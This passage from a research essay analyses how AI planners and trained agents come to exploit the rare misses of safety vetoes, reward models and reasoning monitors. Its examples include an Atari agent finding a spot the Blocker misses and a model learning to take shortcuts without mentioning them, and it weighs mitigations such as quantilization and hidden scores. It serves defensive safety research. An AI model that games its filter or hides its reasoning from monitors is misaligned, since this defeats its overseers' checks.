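Otherwise, each plan gets a weight of max(0, (score − τ)/λ), with τ set so that the weights average 1. The rule chooses the temperature at which

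λ × √χ² = σ,

where √χ² is again the distance between the planner's choices and a random choice among the proposals. For errors of size σ, this amount of search has the best guaranteed result.

With synthetic labels, the rule kept 86–94% of the policy's return on the drawer and plate-slide and succeeded in all 50 runs on each. Averaging the proposals without any search scored slightly higher on both tasks, at 852 and 1,051. With human labels, the rule resulted in no search. The rule beat the policy alone on the hopper, but on the window it was too conservative to get the full benefit of search.

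These results also depended on an oracle, which a real robot wouldn't have, to rank the 100 pairs by their true returns. When one researcher ranked the pairs instead, for a scorer trained on that person's labels, the robot opened the drawer in only 5 of 10 runs. With the other researcher's rankings, it opened the drawer every time. Both researchers had marked about 70% of the pairs as ties, and correcting for this raised the first researcher's result to 10 out of 10. But the rule can't detect a mistake that the scorer shares with the person checking it.

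Labelling the planner's own plans helped most. When the researchers used half of their 500 labels on runs by a planner that used an earlier scorer, hard search on the drawer scored 834 instead of 504. Also penalizing plans on which five scorers disagreed raised the score to 975, higher than the policy alone. The penalty helped little with scorers trained on human labels, where hard search still scored only 261. Scorers trained on the same labels tend to make the same mistakes, and their disagreement understated the true error by a factor of up to 2.8.

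Results from other robot experiments are also mixed. In *RoVer* (2025), which also used a reward scorer, performance generally rose with the number of candidate actions. *Scaling Verification Can Be More Effective than Scaling Policy Learning* (2026) describes a scorer trained on one robot policy's actions. When used with a different policy, it often picked the wrong actions and lowered the success rate, partly because it judged single steps while the new policy produced actions in blocks.

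A veto doesn't need to rank nearly equal plans, so the failure with human labels may not carry over. The problem with testing probably does carry over, which is another reason to measure a veto's miss rate on the plans its own planner proposes.

### Planning against a predicted cost

In *A Plan or an Adversarial Example?*, Tian, Wen and Li (2026) studied planners that search for the sequence of actions with the lowest predicted cost. The cost is the distance between the goal and the ending that a world model predicts for the sequence. Tian, Wen and Li compare a bad plan found this way to an *adversarial example*, an input found by search that a model gets wrong but a person would judge easily. In the standard setup, the planner samples 300 sequences, keeps the 30 with the lowest cost, samples 300 more around those, and repeats this for 30 rounds.

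In a task called Wall, an agent has to pass through a door between two rooms. After 11 rounds of search, the planner's current plan solved 56% of 148 problems. After 30 rounds, it solved 39%, although the predicted cost had kept falling. Doubling the search to 60 rounds reduced success to 28%.

The planner increasingly selected for the model's errors. At round 10, a difference in predicted cost between two candidates corresponded, on average, to a true difference 85% as large. By round 20, this had fallen to 44%.

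Tian and colleagues traced the errors on Wall to a fault in the training data. The agent moved two units per unit of action in the pictures but only one in the recorded positions, so the model predicted half the actual movement. The planner exploited this by choosing actions that were too large. Retraining the model on corrected positions raised success from 39% to 82%. The fault hadn't shown up in the model's ordinary validation error.

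Such failures were common but not universal. The researchers tested thirteen combinations of world model, task and planner, and counted the problems that the planner solved in some round but failed with its final plan. In seven combinations, the planner lost 14% to 68% of the problems it had solved. In the other six, it lost at most 8%, and in two of those it lost none. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026), a theoretical paper, concludes that exploitation is inevitable if the range of possible policies is rich enough, but that some conditions rule it out under a looser definition of exploitation.

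### Why the model couldn't identify the bad plans

Tian and colleagues tested whether a world model's scores could be used to flag plans likely to fail, and found that none separated failures from successes well. They used problems that the planner had solved in an earlier round, and compared the later plans that failed with those that still worked. On a scale where 1 means perfect separation and 0.5 means guessing, the predicted cost scored 0.51 on Wall and 0.55 on Cube, a task in which a robot arm moves a cube. A measure of how far the predicted ending lay from the training data scored 0.47 and 0.46. The best of several other novelty measures scored 0.63.

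All these scores rely on the predicted future, which the planner has already optimized to look like success. For nearly every failing plan, the model predicted an ordinary, successful ending that was as close to the training data as a real picture would be. Scores based on the actions did slightly better on Wall, where many actions were unusually large, but not on Cube, where the failing plans combined ordinary actions in a way the model mispredicted.

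This is the experiment's clearest warning for vetoes. A veto classifier that judged plans only by the world model's predicted outcomes would have had the same problem, and lowering its threshold would have blocked good and bad plans in about equal proportion.

Their *round-trip check* uses the planned actions, the only information the prediction doesn't already contain. A small separate network takes two consecutive predicted states and estimates the action that would lead from the first to the second. If this estimate differs from the planned action, the prediction doesn't fit the plan, and the planner adds a penalty to the cost. These world models predict only one state for every five actions, and many sets of five lead to the same place, so the network estimates the sum of the five actions instead of each one.

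The check raised success on Wall from 39% to 76% after 30 rounds, and on Cube from 64% to 79%. It added at most 3.1% to the planning time. On Wall, only retraining the world model on corrected positions did better:

| Method | Success on Wall |
|---|---|
| Standard planner | 39% |
| Three times as many candidates | 45% |
| Actions limited to the range in the training data | 52% |
| Stopping at the best round | 56% |
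| Penalizing disagreement among five models | 61% |
| Round-trip check | 76% |
| World model retrained on corrected positions | 82% |

The check becomes part of the cost that the planner minimizes, so a longer search may find plans that fool both the model and the check. When the search doubled to 60 rounds, success with the check fell from 76% to 65% on Wall but didn't fall on Cube. The check also hurt some planners that had been working well, in one case cutting success from 67% to 52%. Developers therefore need to measure whether a planner is losing solutions before they add the check.

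Replanning also helped. When the agent could carry out its plan, look again and make a second one, the standard planner solved 88% of the Wall problems, about the same as with the check. But Wall's replanning setup stops each search after 10 rounds, before the plans get worse, and replanning can't undo an irreversible mistake.

### Retrying until a veto accepts

Experiments with an actual veto usually involve little search against it. Mootz and colleagues' maze planner, for example, searched without using the filter's scores, and the filter checked only the action the planner settled on. In *OSGuard* (2026), a test of agents that operate a computer, the filter explains each veto and the agent can revise the action at most twice, so the filter judges at most three proposals in the same situation.

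Retrying alone doesn't make the agent steadily more likely to choose a harmful plan, because it takes the first plan that passes, not the best-scoring one. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (2026) calculates the limit for a system that generates answers until a fallible checker accepts one. The limit follows from the share of answers that are right and the checker's two error rates, just as the danger left after filtering plans follows from the base rate of harmful plans and the filter's error rates.

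Checking each answer several times can make the result worse. In the paper's example, 40% of answers are right, and the checker accepts 90% of those. Of the wrong answers, 60% pass a check 75% of the time, and the rest pass 5% of the time. With one check per answer, 56% of the accepted answers are right. A majority vote over many checks lowers this to 50%, because a wrong answer that passes 75% of single checks will almost always win the vote.

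A veto should instead block an answer if any check rejects it. The example assumes that the checker always accepts the right answers it recognises, so five checks used this way reject no additional right answers. The share of accepted answers that are right rises to 81%.

Retries can also do harm by making the system answer questions it should have left unanswered. *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* (2024) models this with a mixture of easy and hard tasks. Suppose the two kinds are equally common, the system gets 90% of easy tasks and 10% of hard ones right, and the checker accepts every right answer and a tenth of the wrong ones. With a single try, 91% of accepted answers are right, because the checker rejects most attempts at hard tasks. If the system retries until an answer passes, every hard task eventually gets an accepted answer, and only 76% of accepted answers are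 right, even though the checker's error rates are the same. The story filter had a milder version of this problem with violent scenes.

### Picking the best plan that passes

Wachi, Tanabe and Akimoto (2026) ran the most direct test in *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling*. They had a small language model write 256 answers to each of 714 prompts from collections of harmful requests. Llama Guard, an openly available safety classifier, vetoed every answer with an unsafe score above 5%. A separate reward model, Beaver, ranked the remaining answers, and the system returned the top one. They used another classifier to check whether that answer was actually unsafe.

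With one candidate per prompt, 9.1% of the accepted answers were unsafe, compared with 13.4% of the returned answers when there were 256 candidates. Search therefore made the system less safe, though by much less than in the robot experiments.

Most of this increase came from the reward model's ranking. With 256 candidates, 11.7% of the returned answers were unsafe even though at least one safe answer had passed the veto, because the reward model scored an unsafe one higher. Another 1.6% were unsafe because no safe answer had passed.

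Replacing Beaver with another reward model, Skywork, reversed the result. With the same answers and the same veto, searching over 256 candidates reduced unsafe answers from 9.1% to 6.8%. The veto made the same mistakes with both reward models, so whether search made the system more dangerous depended on which answers the reward model scored highly.

Replacing the veto made less difference. With ShieldGemma (another safety classifier) as the veto and the original reward model, unsafe answers rose from 12.1% to 14.8%, a small increase given standard errors of 1.0 and 1.3 percentage points.

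A toy example in the same paper shows how much worse the problem can get. Of all candidates, 39% are safe and pass the veto, 1% are unsafe but pass, and the veto correctly blocks the rest. The safe candidates have a true reward of 0.8 and the unsafe ones 0.2, so an accurate reward model would nearly always rank a safe one highest. But the reward model's errors have a standard deviation of 0.2 for safe candidates and 1.0 for unsafe ones.

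The system returned an unsafe answer 2.3% of the time with one candidate and 99.96% of the time with 8,192. About one candidate in 1,800 is unsafe but passes the veto with a predicted reward above 1.8, while safe candidates score that high only about once in 9 million. A search over 8,192 candidates will therefore typically find four or five of these overrated unsafe answers and no safe answer that scores above 1.8. When the researchers made the errors in predicted reward equally large for safe and unsafe answers, the system stopped choosing unsafe answers by 32 candidates.

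A harmful plan can get the highest score even if harmful plans score worse on average, as long as their scores vary more widely. This is plausible in practice because a reward model trained mostly on ordinary, acceptable answers may make larger errors on strange ones.

Wachi and colleagues also tested a repair similar to Bakshi and Bose's rule, which keeps the selection close to a random choice among the accepted answers. In the toy example, it held the unsafe share to about 2% regardless of the number of candidates. But with Skywork it returned unsafe answers 8.7% of the time, compared with 6.8% for taking the top-ranked answer. Limiting the search protects against a bad ranking but gives up some of the benefit of a good one. It also can't remove unsafe answers that the veto has let through.

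The veto in this experiment was much weaker than a low-threshold veto is meant to be. On a separate set of prompts, it accepted 83% of answers, and about one in eleven of those was unsafe before any search. Search could therefore have raised the unsafe share of accepted answers by a factor of at most about eleven. The most important case for a strict veto is a starting share like one in a million, which search could in principle raise by a factor of a million.

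The candidates were also independent, and the system filtered them only once. A planner that used the veto's scores to write better candidates might do more damage, but the researchers didn't test one.

### Searching within a learned safety limit

Younger (2026), in *Successive Convexification in Learned World Models for Safe Offline Planning*, tested planners that had to respect a learned safety limit, which works much like a veto. A simulated robot moved towards a series of goals while avoiding hazards. A network predicted its distance from the nearest hazard, and Younger subtracted a safety margin to get the robot's clearance, h. A plan passed if, at every step,

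h(next) ≥ 0.95 × h(now),

so the robot could use up at most 5% of its remaining clearance at a time. The planner ranked every plan that passed above every plan that didn't.

Younger ran the two planners that used random sampling with 512 and then 65,536 action sequences per round. On the easier task, the share of runs that ended with the robot hitting a hazard went from 23% to 24% for one planner and from 18% to 26% for the other. On the harder task, the share hardly changed. Each figure comes from 120 runs, so even the rise from 18% to 26% could be due to chance.

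Those totals include collisions that followed plans that passed the limit as well as plans that failed it. When no plan passed, the planner carried out the best one anyway, and 93–98% of the collisions followed a plan that had failed. A true veto would have blocked those plans, although stopping a moving robot doesn't always prevent a collision.

The collisions without any such warning are closer to misses, and they were rare. In 720 runs each, the two sampling planners had 5 and 6 such collisions with the smaller search and 7 and 13 with the larger one, for totals of 11 and 20. Chance could also explain this difference. If misses had grown in proportion to the number of sequences, there would have been far more than 20. The result is encouraging, but the robot had only two controls, and perhaps few dangerous routes looked both safe and rewarding.

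Younger also looked for signs that a planner was exploiting the world model's errors. The planner that used gradients didn't find these errors more easily than random sampling did, even though gradients show how to change each action to improve the predicted result. With plans of 10 steps, every planner overestimated its return by 2.05 to 2.19, and the differences remained small with longer plans.

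This null result is limited because it compares types of planner, not weak and strong search, and concerns the predicted return, not the safety limit. Younger had also trained the model to predict better-than-average outcomes, which built in some overestimation.

The experiment also shows that a filter can be too strict. A wider safety margin has much the same effect as a lower threshold, because fewer plans pass. On the easier task, widening the margin from zero to 0.5 metres cut the gradient planner's collision rate from 57% to 7%, but also lowered its return. On the harder task, a margin of 0.1 or 0.2 metres cut the collision rate from 37% to 13%, but a margin of 0.5 metres raised it to 43%. With so many obstacles, the planner often couldn't find any plan that passed, and it had no safe fallback.

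## What happens when an agent is trained against its filter?

Training can lead an agent to exploit a filter's rare mistakes repeatedly. When the agent gets a harmful plan past the filter, it earns a reward, and the training algorithm makes that plan more likely. A planner that searches at run time usually keeps nothing from one search to the next, so it has to find such a plan again each time.

Suppose one in a million of the agent's proposals is a certain harmful shortcut that the filter accepts, and each success makes the agent 50% more likely to choose it again. After 33 successes, the agent will choose the shortcut more than half the time. This takes about three million proposals on average, including a million to reach the first success. The filter's miss rate on its original test plans hasn't changed, but the agent now mostly proposes a plan the filter misses.

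The agent also learns from being blocked. A blocked plan earns a penalty, or at least no reward, so the agent moves towards similar plans that pass, and in doing so it learns where the filter's boundary lies. Let G be the extra reward for a harmful plan that gets through, P the cost to the agent of a block, and m the filter's miss rate. Compared with an acceptable plan, a harmful one pays off on average if

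m·G > (1 − m)·P.

If the filter misses one harmful plan in 1,000, a penalty of about a thousandth of G is enough to deter an agent that picks harmful plans at random. But miss rates differ between kinds of plan. If the filter misses one kind 90% of the time, the penalty for that kind has to exceed nine times G. If it always misses a kind, no penalty is large enough, because the agent never incurs it.

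Baum (2026), in *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, concludes that more training under such incentives can make an agent less safe by making it better at evading its monitor. The agent comes to treat safety rules as obstacles to get around, when it should treat them as evidence of what its developers want. We can't infer from this argument about incentives how quickly a real agent would find the gaps.

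### Blocking catastrophes in Atari games

In *Trial without Error* (2017), Saunders, Sastry and colleagues trained agents against a learned veto in three Atari games. For the first 4.5 hours, a researcher watched the game at reduced speed. When the agent was about to do something catastrophic, the researcher substituted a safe action and gave the agent a penalty instead of its usual reward. A small image-recognition network, the Blocker, then learned to imitate these decisions from the screen image and the agent's proposed action. It took over for the next 12 to 24 hours, with the game at full speed.

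The researchers wanted the Blocker to miss almost nothing, so they started with a very low threshold, which causes many false alarms, and gradually raised it until the agent could learn the game. As with Redwood's story filter, the threshold depended on how much caution the task allowed, without regard to how much harm a miss would do.

Nothing that happens in an Atari game is really a catastrophe, so they picked an outcome in each game to count as one:

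| Game | Catastrophe | Result with the Blocker |
|---|---|---|
| Pong | Moving the paddle close to the bottom of the screen | None |
| Space Invaders | Shooting the player's own defensive barriers | None |
| Road Runner | Losing a life on Level 1 | 0.0001 deaths per frame, down from 0.005 |

Agents without oversight caused more than 10,000 catastrophes in each game. The Blocker didn't seem to slow learning. In Road Runner it cut deaths by a factor of 50, to 0.0001 per frame, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

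### How the Road Runner agent got past the Blocker

In Road Runner, the player runs from a coyote and loses a life if it catches up. Escaping on Level 1 is easy, but learning agents often discover that they can score more by dying. Dying at the right moment makes the player repeat part of Level 1, where points are easier to earn than on Level 2. A working Blocker would have prevented this.

With an early version of the Blocker, deaths were very rare at first, but after about 16 million frames the agent died almost as often as one with no oversight. Videos showed that it had found a new version of the trick. It ran along the very top of the screen to the right-hand corner and waited there for the coyote. That position looks different from the rest of the game, which is presumably why the Blocker accepted it. Agents had found other inputs that fooled an even earlier Blocker.

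The death rate had also jumped a few times before that, so the Blocker had already failed in other ways. But the agent's score fell during those jumps, so training steered it away from those failures and the jumps didn't last. The later failure persisted because it raised the agent's score.

Testing a filter before relying on it can miss failures that appear only after long training. The Blocker had learned from 20,000 frames, and the agent needed about 16 million, or 800 times as many, to find the corner. A developer who checked the system after 15 million frames would have seen a low death rate and might reasonably have declared it safe.

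Part of the failure came from labeling errors. Saunders and colleagues spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 frames, then retrained the Blocker. This cut the average death rate from 0.002 to 0.0001 per frame but didn't eliminate deaths. So the first agent had been exploiting errors in the labels at least as much as any deep weakness of the network.

### Why Pong and Space Invaders held

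The forbidden zone in Pong is very easy to recognise. The Blocker only needs to see the paddle's height, and a paddle near the bottom of the screen always looks much the same. It learned the rule from about 120 examples of catastrophes. In Scrivens's terms, the harmful and harmless actions were very far apart, so a strict threshold blocked few harmless actions. But a road runner can meet a coyote in many places and ways, and the training frames didn't include them all.

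The agents also had little to gain from the catastrophes in the two simpler games. Entering the zone in Pong earns no points. Shooting a slit in the barriers could be a useful tactic in Space Invaders, but the agent didn't appear to use it even when it was free to.

One test in Pong suggests that the first explanation matters more. The researchers took an agent they had previously rewarded for entering the forbidden zone and put it under the Blocker. The Blocker still stopped every attempt, as it did with several other agents, including one that used a different learning algorithm. The zone-seeking agent had a strong habit of trying to enter the zone, but unlike the Road Runner agent, it had apparently not had long training in getting past its filter.

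All three catastrophes were also easy to avert at the last moment. The researchers deliberately left out mistakes such as losing a point in Pong, where the fatal error can come hundreds of frames earlier. A veto on single actions would do much worse at preventing such mistakes.

### Can the penalty replace the veto?

If the agent learns to avoid whatever the filter blocks, developers might hope to remove the filter eventually. Saunders and colleagues tested something close to this by penalizing agents for catastrophes without blocking them. In Pong and Road Runner, the agents never stopped causing catastrophes, even though the penalty for one was larger than anything they could earn in a whole game.

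In Pong, the reason was forgetting. An agent that avoids the zone gets no fresh reminders that the zone is bad, and as it goes on learning other things, the lesson fades until it tries again and pays the penalty. The researchers measured how often a trained agent attempted a catastrophe while the Blocker was in place:

| Agent | Attempts per game |
|---|---|
| Still learning, some randomness in its choices | 0.012 |
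| Still learning, always picks its top choice | 0.079 |
| Learning switched off, some randomness | 0.003 |
| Learning switched off, always picks its top choice | 0 |

Long after the agent had mastered the game, its probability of making a forbidden move still drifted between one in a billion and three in ten. A modern agent with fixed weights wouldn't forget like this during use, but any further training could bring the problem back.

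The same success at avoiding catastrophes makes it harder to collect examples for the filter. Saunders and colleagues estimate the human time needed as

time per label × (observations per catastrophe) × (catastrophes needed).

In Pong, collecting 120 examples of catastrophes took a little over four hours, at 0.8 seconds per observation and one catastrophe every 166 observations. Once the agent had learned to stay away from the zone, it attempted a catastrophe only about once in 100,000 observations, so collecting the same number of examples would have taken 110 days of continuous watching. A filter's examples therefore tend to come from early in training, while the misses that matter come later, when the agent is skilled. In *Q&A with William Saunders* (2020), Saunders says that if some kinds of action appear only late in training, a person has to keep watching throughout or have a way to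 detect when something new is happening.

### Training against a reward model

Researchers have measured the effect of training against a scorer much more precisely with reward models, which predict how much people will like an answer. As with run-time search, the effect is probably stronger with a reward model than with a veto.

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*, Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) used a large "gold" reward model in place of human labelers to avoid the cost of human labels. They trained smaller reward models on the gold model's preferences, optimized a language model against one of the smaller models, and checked the result with the gold model. As optimization continued, the small model's score kept rising while the gold score rose and then fell, a pattern called *overoptimization*.

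They measured how far the language model had moved with the *Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence*. If Q is the reference distribution (the language model's original behaviour) and P its behaviour after optimization, this is

KL = Σ P(answer) × ln(P(answer)/Q(answer)).

Picking the best of 1,000 answers gives a KL of about 5.9, and picking the best of 60,000 gives about 10. With d for the square root of the KL, the gold score fits these curves, where α and β depend on the reward model:

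- d·(α − β·d) for picking the best of n answers
- d·(α − β·ln d) for reinforcement learning, where the model learns from its scores

The sharpest numerical difference between searching and training seems to me to be how much more optimization it takes to lose the true gain after it peaks. For best-of-n, the gain peaks at d = α/(2β) and falls to zero at twice that distance. Because KL grows only with the logarithm of n, a gain that peaked at 1,000 answers would take around 50 billion to disappear. In reinforcement learning, the gain falls to zero at about 2.7 times the peak distance. Since d grows roughly in proportion to the number of training steps, training for about 2.7 times as many steps as it took to reach the peak would be enough to lose the gain.

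Reinforcement learning needs a larger KL divergence than best-of-n sampling for the same gain, but its gold score peaked slightly higher. Larger reward models and more training data also raised the peak. A larger language model didn't overoptimize noticeably more, but Gao and colleagues compared only two sizes. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) cites other work in which more capable agents often exploited a faulty reward more, earning higher scores while doing worse on the true goal.

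Later work has found the same pattern in other kinds of training. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) reports that the reinforcement-learning curve also fits methods that train directly on people's preferences, which have no separate reward model to exploit. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), scorers that reason before they judge aren't necessarily more robust.

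Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, ask how far a given amount of data lets developers optimize. In their model, the true values of possible answers follow a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and a share p of all answers is relevant to any one prompt. With M comparisons between answers, no method can gain more than

σ × √(2 × min(KL, ln(1 + 2pM))).

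Beyond a KL of about ln(1 + 2pM), more optimization can't raise the greatest possible gain and may only select for the scorer's errors. If p is 1%, that KL is 5.3 with 10,000 comparisons and 12.2 with 10 million, so a thousand times as much data raises the greatest possible gain by only about half. The formula fitted the results of experiments with up to 300,000 comparisons well, but those experiments tested best-of-n and a way of reweighting answers, not reinforcement learning itself.

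### When staying close to the original behaviour doesn't help

Developers often subtract a penalty of β × KL from the reward to discourage the agent from moving far from the reference distribution. (This β sets the penalty's strength and is unrelated to the β in Gao's curves.) In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the penalty acted much like stopping training early and didn't measurably improve the gold score at a given KL, though they warn that this may depend on their settings.

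*Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) proves that the penalty can fail completely if the scorer's errors are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that very large errors are much more common than under a bell curve. Suppose the chance that an answer's score is too high by more than x is 1/x². One answer in a million is then overrated by more than 1,000. If the agent learns to give such answers 1% of the time and otherwise behaves as before, its average score rises by at least 10, with a KL divergence of only 0.08.

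With more extreme errors, the agent can raise its score with an even smaller KL. One answer in a trillion is overrated by more than a million. If the agent gives such answers once in 100,000 times, its average score also rises by at least 10, for a KL of 0.00015. Its true performance hardly changes, and almost any KL penalty would allow this. If the errors followed a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1, the same rise would need a KL of at least 50.

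Kwa and colleagues prove a more hopeful result for *light-tailed* errors, such as those that follow a bell curve. If the errors are unrelated to the answers' true value, and that value has no upper limit, weakening the penalty enough makes true performance as high as one likes. They concede that real errors probably are related to true value.

They also looked for heavy tails in two real reward models by scoring tens of thousands of random or machine-written texts. The scores mostly looked light-tailed. A search for high-scoring strings found only gibberish that the original language model would practically never write. Using the best of these strings 1% of the time would have produced a KL divergence of 13.35 and raised the average score by less than 0.03, so a KL penalty would have worked well against that attack.

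A veto's score lies between 0 and 1, so it can't be heavy-tailed, and Kwa and colleagues note that a bounded reward prevents the complete failure. But a bounded reward can still leave a rare, harmful plan worth taking. The optimal agent under a KL penalty with weight β multiplies each plan's original probability by e^(reward/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1. Suppose a harmful shortcut that the filter misses starts at a probability of one in a million and earns a reward 1 higher than every other plan. The agent then takes the shortcut about 2% of the time if β is 0.1, and 99.8% of the time if β is 0.05.

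The KL penalty is a poor guard against this because it measures how much the agent's behaviour has changed overall, and a catastrophe may require only a small change. It protects best against plans the original agent would almost never have produced, like the gibberish strings, and less well against much more ordinary ones, like deleting a failing test.

### Penalizing what the agent writes

Many current agents write out their reasoning before they act, and developers read it for signs of trouble. A small training run at Google, which was not part of any production model, shows what can happen when training also acts directly on this reasoning. *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026) quotes the details from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026).

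During training, words associated with shortcuts became 61% less frequent in the reasoning, so a developer who counted those words would have thought the model was improving. But features of the model's solutions that suggest a shortcut became 26% more common, and the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the number of shortcuts also grew by 26%, the unmentioned ones roughly quadrupled, while the mentioned ones fell by only about a tenth.

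In a comparable run where training did not use the model's reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. Training on the reasoning therefore probably caused the model to stop mentioning them, though the runs were small.

An agent penalized for its reasoning can avoid the penalty by changing its words while acting exactly as before. To get past a veto on its actions, it has to change the action, and many of the changes that would satisfy the filter also make the action less harmful. For example, an agent that can't delete a database may leave it alone. But the change doesn't always reduce the harm, as with the Road Runner agent, which kept dying but in a different place.

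The distinction disappears if the veto classifier reads the agent's reasoning. Blocks then depend partly on that reasoning, so training on them would discourage the agent from reasoning candidly, as seems to have happened in Google's run. The filter and the people who label its training examples would both lose some of their evidence.

Reasoning may not stay honest even if it is left out of training. Baum argues that rewarding results can favour motivated reasoning even when nothing scores the reasoning directly. In *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL*, a replication with openly available models, adding a KL penalty led a model to learn shortcuts while writing as though it were solving the problem. The penalty presumably kept its reasoning close to the original style while the reward changed what it did.

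## What makes a veto harder to exploit?

Developers can make a filter's misses harder to reach by limiting the planner's search, hiding the filter's scores, adding a second filter, or retraining the filter on plans that got past it. None of these removes every miss, and most reduce usefulness somewhat. Restricting what the agent can do reduces the harm from plans the filter still misses.

### Limiting the search

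A *quantilizer* draws plans from a reference distribution, such as the actions a person might take, and ranks them by goal score. It then picks one at random from the top fraction q, instead of always taking the highest-scoring plan. Jessica Taylor of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) proposed this design, which MIRI's *New paper* (2015) summarises.

If the reference distribution produces a plan with probability D, the quantilizer picks that plan with probability at most D/q. Its expected harm is therefore at most

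(1/q) × expected harm under the reference distribution.

If q is 1% and one plan in a million is catastrophic, the risk is at most one in 10,000, even if the catastrophic plans have the highest goal scores.

For a planner behind a veto, the reference distribution is the plans that pass. In the earlier example with ten million proposals, about one accepted plan in a million was harmful, and the planner that took the best one almost always did harm. Suppose it picks from a top fraction instead, and goal scores follow a bell curve:

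| Planner picks at random from | Average goal score (standard deviations above the mean) | Highest possible risk |
|---|---|---|
| All accepted plans | 0 | 1 in a million |
| Top 10% | 1.8 | 1 in 100,000 |
| Top 1% | 2.7 | 1 in 10,000 |
| Top 0.1% | 3.4 | 1 in 1,000 |
| The single best of ten million | 5.3 | 100% |

Choosing from the top 1% of plans instead of the top 10% multiplies the possible risk by ten but raises the average score by only 0.9 standard deviations, and narrowing to the top 0.1% adds even less. A little search therefore gets much of the benefit with a small fraction of the possible risk.

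*How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?* (Carey, 2019) restates Taylor's proof that no rule has a better worst case than quantilization if developers know only that the reference distribution does little harm on average. But if the goal score overlooks benefits as well as harms, imitating the reference distribution can have a better guarantee, because a quantilizer may drop the plans that provided those benefits.

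Agents that take many steps are a bigger problem. MIRI notes that quantilizers behave poorly in repeated games. For example, suppose a catastrophe requires two particular steps in a row, and each has a probability of one in 1,000 under the reference distribution, so both occur in one in a million plans. An agent that quantilizes each step separately, with q at 1%, could take each with a probability of one in ten, and both with a probability of one in 100. Quantilizing whole plans would limit the probability of both to one in 10,000. *Quantilal control for finite MDPs* extends the method to long sequences of decisions and gives an efficient algorithm, but it assumes that costs are independent, which this catastrophe seems to violate.

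Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with faulty goal scores. In video pinball, a player can keep scoring by trapping the ball between two bumpers, which Carey counted as cheating. The quantilizers learned to imitate the highest-scoring human recordings, and they did better on all three tasks than agents that maximised the faulty score. Compared with imitating all the recordings, the strictest quantilizer did clearly better on one task, but quantilizers did somewhat worse on the other two, including pinball, the only task where the guarantee applied. Scarce data may partly explain this, since the top 1% of the 380 pinball recordings is only about four games.

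*Best-of-N Test-Time Steering Can Lead to Reward Hacking…* (Khattar, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested how a veto holds up as search increases. A simulated robot arm had to move objects without breaking safety rules, such as not touching an obstacle or a human hand. At each decision, a policy proposed 75 short actions, and a simulator with deliberate errors predicted their results. The researchers saved these candidates and later worked out which one a planner with a veto would have chosen. The veto removes every action that the simulator predicts will break a rule, and the planner takes the remaining action with the highest task score. The planner would have chosen an unsafe action in 95 decisions when given the first 5 candidates and in 161 when given all 75.

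Fifteen times as many candidates produced only 1.7 times as many misses. Some of that increase may come from the counting, because the researchers left out decisions where no candidate passed, and there were presumably fewer of those with 75 candidates.

They also tried gentler selection, which favours high scores without always taking the top one. This test used a combined score for safety and progress instead of a veto. With 75 candidates, the gentler method cut the share of runs with a violation under three kinds of simulator error: from 7.8% to 5.2%, from 9.5% to 7.2%, and from 9.8% to 8.2%. Each gain came from a different setting, though, and a developer wouldn't know in advance which one to use.

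*Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain assumptions, true reward has at most one turning point as search gets stronger. Developers can then look for the best search strength by measuring true reward at several strengths, much as Bakshi and Bose's calibrated rule uses a person's rankings to decide how hard to search. This is practical for answer quality, but measuring a harm rate of one in a million would take millions of trials at each strength.

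### Capping retries and hiding scores

A cap on retries helps when a planner keeps proposing harmful plans. If every proposal is harmful and the filter misses one in 1,000, a planner with three tries gets one through about 0.3% of the time, while a planner with 1,000 tries succeeds 63% of the time. A cap of three rarely blocks harmless work if false alarms are independent. At a false-alarm rate of 25%, all three tries are flagged in only 1.6% of harmless cases.

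A cap also limits the damage from retrying on hard tasks. In the earlier example with easy and hard tasks, 91% of accepted answers are right with one try and 76% with unlimited retries. A cap of three gives 84%, but leaves about half of the hard tasks unanswered. On coding problems, *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling* finds that the best number of attempts is often below ten, because the harm from accepting wrong answers outweighs the benefit of finding more right ones.

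When the retries run out, the system needs something safe to do. In Mootz and colleagues' maze, the robot braked. They tested this fallback in 2,500 simulated runs, and the ball always came to rest within ten braking actions and touched nothing afterwards. Many software agents can stop and ask, but a robot carrying a hot pan or an agent halfway through moving a database may not have such a simple safe option.

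The cap counts only the plans a planner submits. A planner that can predict the filter's scores could compare a million plans privately and submit only the best one, so the scores are worth hiding.

Suppose a harmful plan gets past a filter only if ten details are right, and each has ten options. If the planner sees a score that falls with every correct detail, it can find the right options one detail at a time, in at most 100 tries. If it sees only "accept" or "block", it has to get all ten right at once, which takes billions of tries. Real scores aren't this tidy, but the example suggests that a filter should return as little information as possible. Even the reason for a block helps a planner get past the filter, although a well-behaved agent may need it to correct a plan.

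Hiding the score fails if the planner can build a good enough substitute for the filter. Classifiers with similar training data tend to have similar weaknesses, and most attacks that fooled Redwood's final story filter also fooled its earlier versions.

Developers can also keep the filter out of training, so that the agent is never rewarded for getting past it. As an invented example, suppose 1% of an agent's plans are harmful and the filter misses one in 1,000 of those, so that one plan in 100,000 is both harmful and accepted. After training against the filter, perhaps only one plan in 10,000 is harmful, but the filter misses half of those because the agent has learned which ones pass. One plan in 20,000 is then both harmful and accepted, five times as many as before, even though the agent proposes far fewer harmful plans. Training against the filter could instead make the agent safer, and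 an agent trained without it may learn harmful shortcuts that the filter would have blocked.

### Blocking the unfamiliar

A filter can also refuse any plan that differs too much from its training data, even if the plan's harm score is low. This is close to the protection Yudkowsky wanted from conservative concepts.

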